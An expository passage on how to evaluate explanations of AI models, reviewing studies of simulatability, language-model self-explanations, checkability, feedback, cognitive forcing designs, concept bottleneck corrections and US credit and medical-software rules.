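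A high score shows that people have learned something about how the model behaves, but the score depends on which inputs the researchers choose. With the analyst's income rule, for example, people could predict most of the postcode bank's ordinary decisions but would wrongly expect it to approve a southerner whose pay rose above £30,000.

People can also predict a model's outputs by working out the right answers themselves, without knowing anything about the model. *ALMANACS* (2023), a set of simulatability tests for language models, warns that if a model is usually right, an explanation could help people predict its answers just by teaching them the subject.

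In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) avoided this problem by using as many wrong outputs as right ones. They recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted how a neural network would classify film reviews, and others predicted whether one would classify a person as earning more than $50,000. The students made predictions first without explanations and then with them. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the network produced its output.

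One of the five explanation methods was LIME. Another, Anchors, gave a rule that determines the outcome. A third showed a similar known case, a fourth showed a series of edits that would reverse the prediction, and the fifth combined the other four. The table shows the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, and their average rating.

| Explanation | Change, income data | Rating | Change, film reviews | Rating |
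|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | 5.36 | +1.0 | 4.78 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | 4.99 | +1.7 | 3.86 |
| Similar case | +1.7 | 4.20 | +3.7 | 4.45 |
| Edits | +5.3 | 4.61 | −1.9 | 3.85 |
| All four | +0.3 | 5.10 | +3.8 | 4.47 |

Only LIME's gain on the income data was statistically significant, and LIME also had the highest rating there. But the combined explanation had the second-highest rating on the same data and hardly helped. On the film reviews, students again rated LIME highest, although it raised their accuracy by only one point.

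Hase and Bansal then checked whether students predicted better after seeing explanations they had rated highly, and found no evidence that they did. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. For the income data, the range was −2.6 to +5.3.

The researchers rightly say that they haven't shown that there is no association. The study was too small to rule out an increase in accuracy of five points for each rating point. If that were the true figure, an explanation rated 6 would go with about 20 points more accuracy than one rated 2, and ratings would be quite useful.

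Even a reliable gain in simulatability would not show that people can catch a model's mistakes, as the experiment with flat prices found.

### Asking a language model follow-up questions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, adapted the test for explanations in words. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The researchers ask the model about penguins and see whether the reader was right. They call the result *precision*:

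precision = follow-up questions where the reader's expectation matched the model's answer / all follow-up questions where the explanation implied an answer

In one example, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 said it wasn't. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it gave the reader a false idea of how the model would answer a related question.

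On factual yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. People also rated how plausible the explanations were, based on their accuracy and logic. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012).

Precision can detect bad explanations, since it fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when models had to argue for an answer they had not chosen. The plausibility ratings were noisier, with a correlation of only 0.388 between different people's ratings. That noise would weaken any link between plausibility and precision, but would probably not hide a strong one. The result is therefore good evidence against using plausibility to choose between explanations, at least for these two older models.

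In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) measured people's confidence directly. They asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the prediction, out of 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

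Confidence rose by more than a point, while accuracy rose by two percentage points, which could easily be chance. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the question a second time, but participants' comments suggest that the explanations also contributed. One person read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that it would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite the comparison as an example of a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's answer.

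Many newer studies use language models instead of people to make the predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers improved other models' predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations of mistakes and unusual behaviour did not help other models at first. After researchers trained the explaining models, the models' explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, but these claims were often wrong.

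People may not react as these predictors do. Explanations raised the accuracy of Hong and Roth's two language-model judges by about 15 and 30 points on average, compared with two points for people. On the questions that people answered, a model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, so how closely models match people may depend on how researchers set up the task.

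### Checking the answer

A doctor may care more about whether a model's answer is right than about predicting what the model will do. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. On this view, an explanation doesn't have to describe the model's reasoning.

Suppose an AI says that 8,633 is not prime and explains that it equals 89 × 97. Finding those factors by hand would take a while, but a reader can multiply them in a minute and confirm that the answer is right, whether the AI calculated the factors or copied them from a table.

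To test *checkability*, researchers can show people right and wrong answers and measure whether an explanation widens the gap between how often they accept the right ones and how often they accept the wrong ones. They should also measure how long checking takes, since an explanation is of little use if solving the problem from scratch is just as quick.

Being able to check an explanation doesn't show that it gives the model's reasons. The bail model that used race could have produced a checkable argument for many of its correct predictions without revealing that it used race. People can also check the wrong thing. A doctor can confirm that a patient's lactate is high, but that doesn't settle whether the patient has sepsis. Fok and Weld think that most decisions can't be verified easily, whatever the explanation. For example, no explanation lets a doctor verify today that a patient will develop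 sepsis tomorrow.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied a task where people could check some of the evidence. They ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with AI systems. In one part of each game, the players agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%.

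Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one case, one AI agreed with the team's answer with 95% confidence, and another gave a different answer with 80% confidence. A player trusted the second AI's citation more because it came from the question itself, and the team switched to that AI's answer, which was correct.

This supports Fok and Weld's theory only weakly, because the researchers didn't decide at random which explanations would cite clues. AIs that cited clues may also have been better at the quiz or answered easier questions.

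Players didn't always look for the right signs either. Gor and colleagues examined 57 features of the explanations. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question, as rated by a language model, were among the best signs that an answer was right. Players' choices were more closely linked to surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. Only one feature, whether the explanation drew on evidence in the question, was among the six best predictors of both right answers and players' choices. An AI developer could therefore try to please players by adding quotations that provide no evidence.

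*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes that experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of trying to explain a black box afterwards. These tests would give a hospital the track record it needs anyway, but that record doesn't help a doctor who suspects that a particular alert is one of the system's errors.

### Learning from results

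People can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones without any explanation if they get feedback on their judgements. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged 50 times whether an AI was right. They could base their judgements only on the AI's stated confidence, and learned after each one whether they had been correct.

| AI's confidence scores | Accuracy, first ten judgements | Accuracy, last ten judgements |
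|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so high confidence meant a likely mistake | 42% | 69% |

With ordinary confidence scores, people at first accepted 72% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones. By the end, they accepted 90% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved far more than in the experiments with explanations, so a fair test of an explanation would compare it with giving people a confidence score and some practice.

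But the researchers had made the scores unusually informative. Someone who used them perfectly would have been right 97% of the time, whereas players in the quiz tournaments who went by the AIs' confidence were right only 52.3% of the time. Even so, 44% of the people who saw reversed scores failed to learn the pattern. Doctors also seldom get such prompt feedback.

### Making people think first

Some designs try to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants tried to reduce the carbohydrates in meals by swapping ingredients, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In one design, participants had to make their own choice before they saw the advice. In another they had to wait for the advice, and in the third they had to ask for it.

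The researchers measured how often people followed the AI's wrong advice. The three designs reduced this overreliance compared with showing people only the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it the most. A company that chose a design by users' ratings would therefore have rejected the ones that best protected people from the AI's mistakes.

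These ratings differ somewhat from confidence in a model's reasons, since participants may have disliked the extra effort while finding the explanations just as convincing. The experiment is still strong evidence against asking users which version of a system they like, a common way of applying the confidence criterion. Most of the experts in the sleep study also preferred the method that left them further from the clinic's total.

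People who follow wrong advice less often may also be rejecting more good advice, so researchers have to measure both. The designs helped most among people who said they enjoyed demanding mental work, so in a hospital they might be least helpful to the staff most inclined to accept whatever the screen shows.

### Correcting the model's concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* makes its prediction in two stages. For a picture of a skin growth, it first estimates whether features such as scaling are present, then uses only those estimates to predict whether the growth is malignant. If a doctor disagrees with one of the estimates, she can change it and see whether the prediction changes.

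In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave such a model to 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in skin disease. Each participant decided whether each of ten pictures showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless growth. The model classified 70% of the pictures correctly.

When participants left the concepts alone, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, nearly 12 percentage points more often than it was right. When they changed any concepts, they agreed with its original prediction 65.6% of the time, about 4 percentage points less often than it was right. Furby and colleagues conclude that making corrections helped participants match their trust to the model's accuracy.

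The figures don't show this, because participants chose when to make corrections and probably did so more often when they already doubted the model. A person can also agree with a model about as often as it is right and still accept its mistakes. Suppose a model is right about seven of ten pictures, and two doctors each agree with it on seven. The first agrees on the seven it got right and disagrees on the other three, so she gets all ten right. The second agrees on only four of those seven and on all three mistakes, so he gets four right.

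If corrections had helped participants choose the right cases, those who made corrections should have made better diagnoses. They were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who made none. The study found no sign of a benefit, though with only 12 participants it could have missed one.

Corrections can show how the model responds to a change. Participants made 93 corrections, and only 14 changed the model's prediction. The corrections often made the list of concepts more accurate without making the prediction more accurate. The model apparently weighted these features differently than the doctors did, which nobody could have seen from the list alone.

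A doctor discovers this only if she changes a concept, and five of the 12 participants never did. Corrections may also have a different effect on people who know less. In a second study, 104 people, none of them professional players, played blackjack with advice from similar models. When they changed concepts, they agreed with the model more often (86.7% compared with 77.1%), but those who made changes didn't play significantly better.

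### Two legal standards

US law has two standards for explanations, and neither refers to confidence. The older one comes from credit law. Under Regulation B, a lender that rejects an applicant must give her the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. According to the official commentary, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

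The bank that used postcodes would break this rule if it told the rejected southerner that her income was too low, even if she found that convincing. The commentary also says that a lender must disclose the actual reason even when the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness, and gives the age of a car as an example. So whether an applicant finds a reason convincing doesn't determine whether it meets the standard.

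This is close to a legal requirement of faithfulness, and it has the same difficulty. A lender with a complicated model may need a method such as SHAP to find out which factors mattered, and somebody has to test whether that method describes the model correctly. The rule also doesn't require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. She might be given "length of residence" as a reason and not know how many more years she would need.

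The other standard is for medical software. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises developers to describe in plain language how the software works, what data it was developed on and how well it did in testing.

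This standard is closer to checkability. It protects patients only if clinicians have the time and knowledge to review a recommendation, and an urgent alert may leave them too little time. Even clinicians who can review a recommendation may miss a mistake. Jabbour's participants had heat maps that showed the models' faults, but most of the harm remained. A developer could provide better evidence by giving clinicians a mix of right and wrong recommendations and measuring how many of the wrong ones they catch.

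Neither standard depends on whether the applicant or the clinician was convinced. A lender can comply even if the applicant thinks its reasons are absurd, and a clinician may well reject a recommendation after reviewing its basis.

### What confidence ratings are still good for

Confidence ratings can help predict whether people will use a model. In the hotel experiment, people who reported more trust were more likely to follow the classifier's advice. If doctors give a sepsis alert very low ratings, the hospital should expect many of them to ignore it, and should find out why before it pays for the software. Trust is a reasonable measure for people who want others to adopt the models they build, and Davis and colleagues observe that such people favour it.

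Once people have started using a model, what they do is a better guide. In another part of the quiz tournaments, teams could stop an AI from answering for them. They did this less often when the AI had recently done well, and Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points because of these decisions. A hospital could similarly record how often doctors dismiss an alert and compare this with how often the alert was wrong.

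Low confidence can also prompt an investigation. In the earlier example of 100 models, a doctor objected to 10% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. Suppose five doctors inspect every model, and the hospital investigates whenever at least one of them objects. If the doctors judge independently, it will investigate:

sound models: 80 × (1 − 0.9^5) ≈ 33

unsound models: 20 × (1 − 0.7^5) ≈ 17

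The hospital would investigate 17 of the 20 unsound models, compared with six if it asked only one doctor. It would also investigate 33 sound ones. The real benefit would be smaller because doctors' judgements aren't fully independent, so including people with different expertise would help.

To use ratings this way, the hospital has to look at individual objections instead of the average. If nine doctors rate their confidence in a model at 6 out of 7 and the tenth rates it at 1, the average is still 5.5. The tenth doctor may have misunderstood the explanation, or she may be the only one who noticed that the model was using her colleagues' orders for blood cultures. The hospital can find out by asking her what she objects to, then changing the input she names and running the model again.
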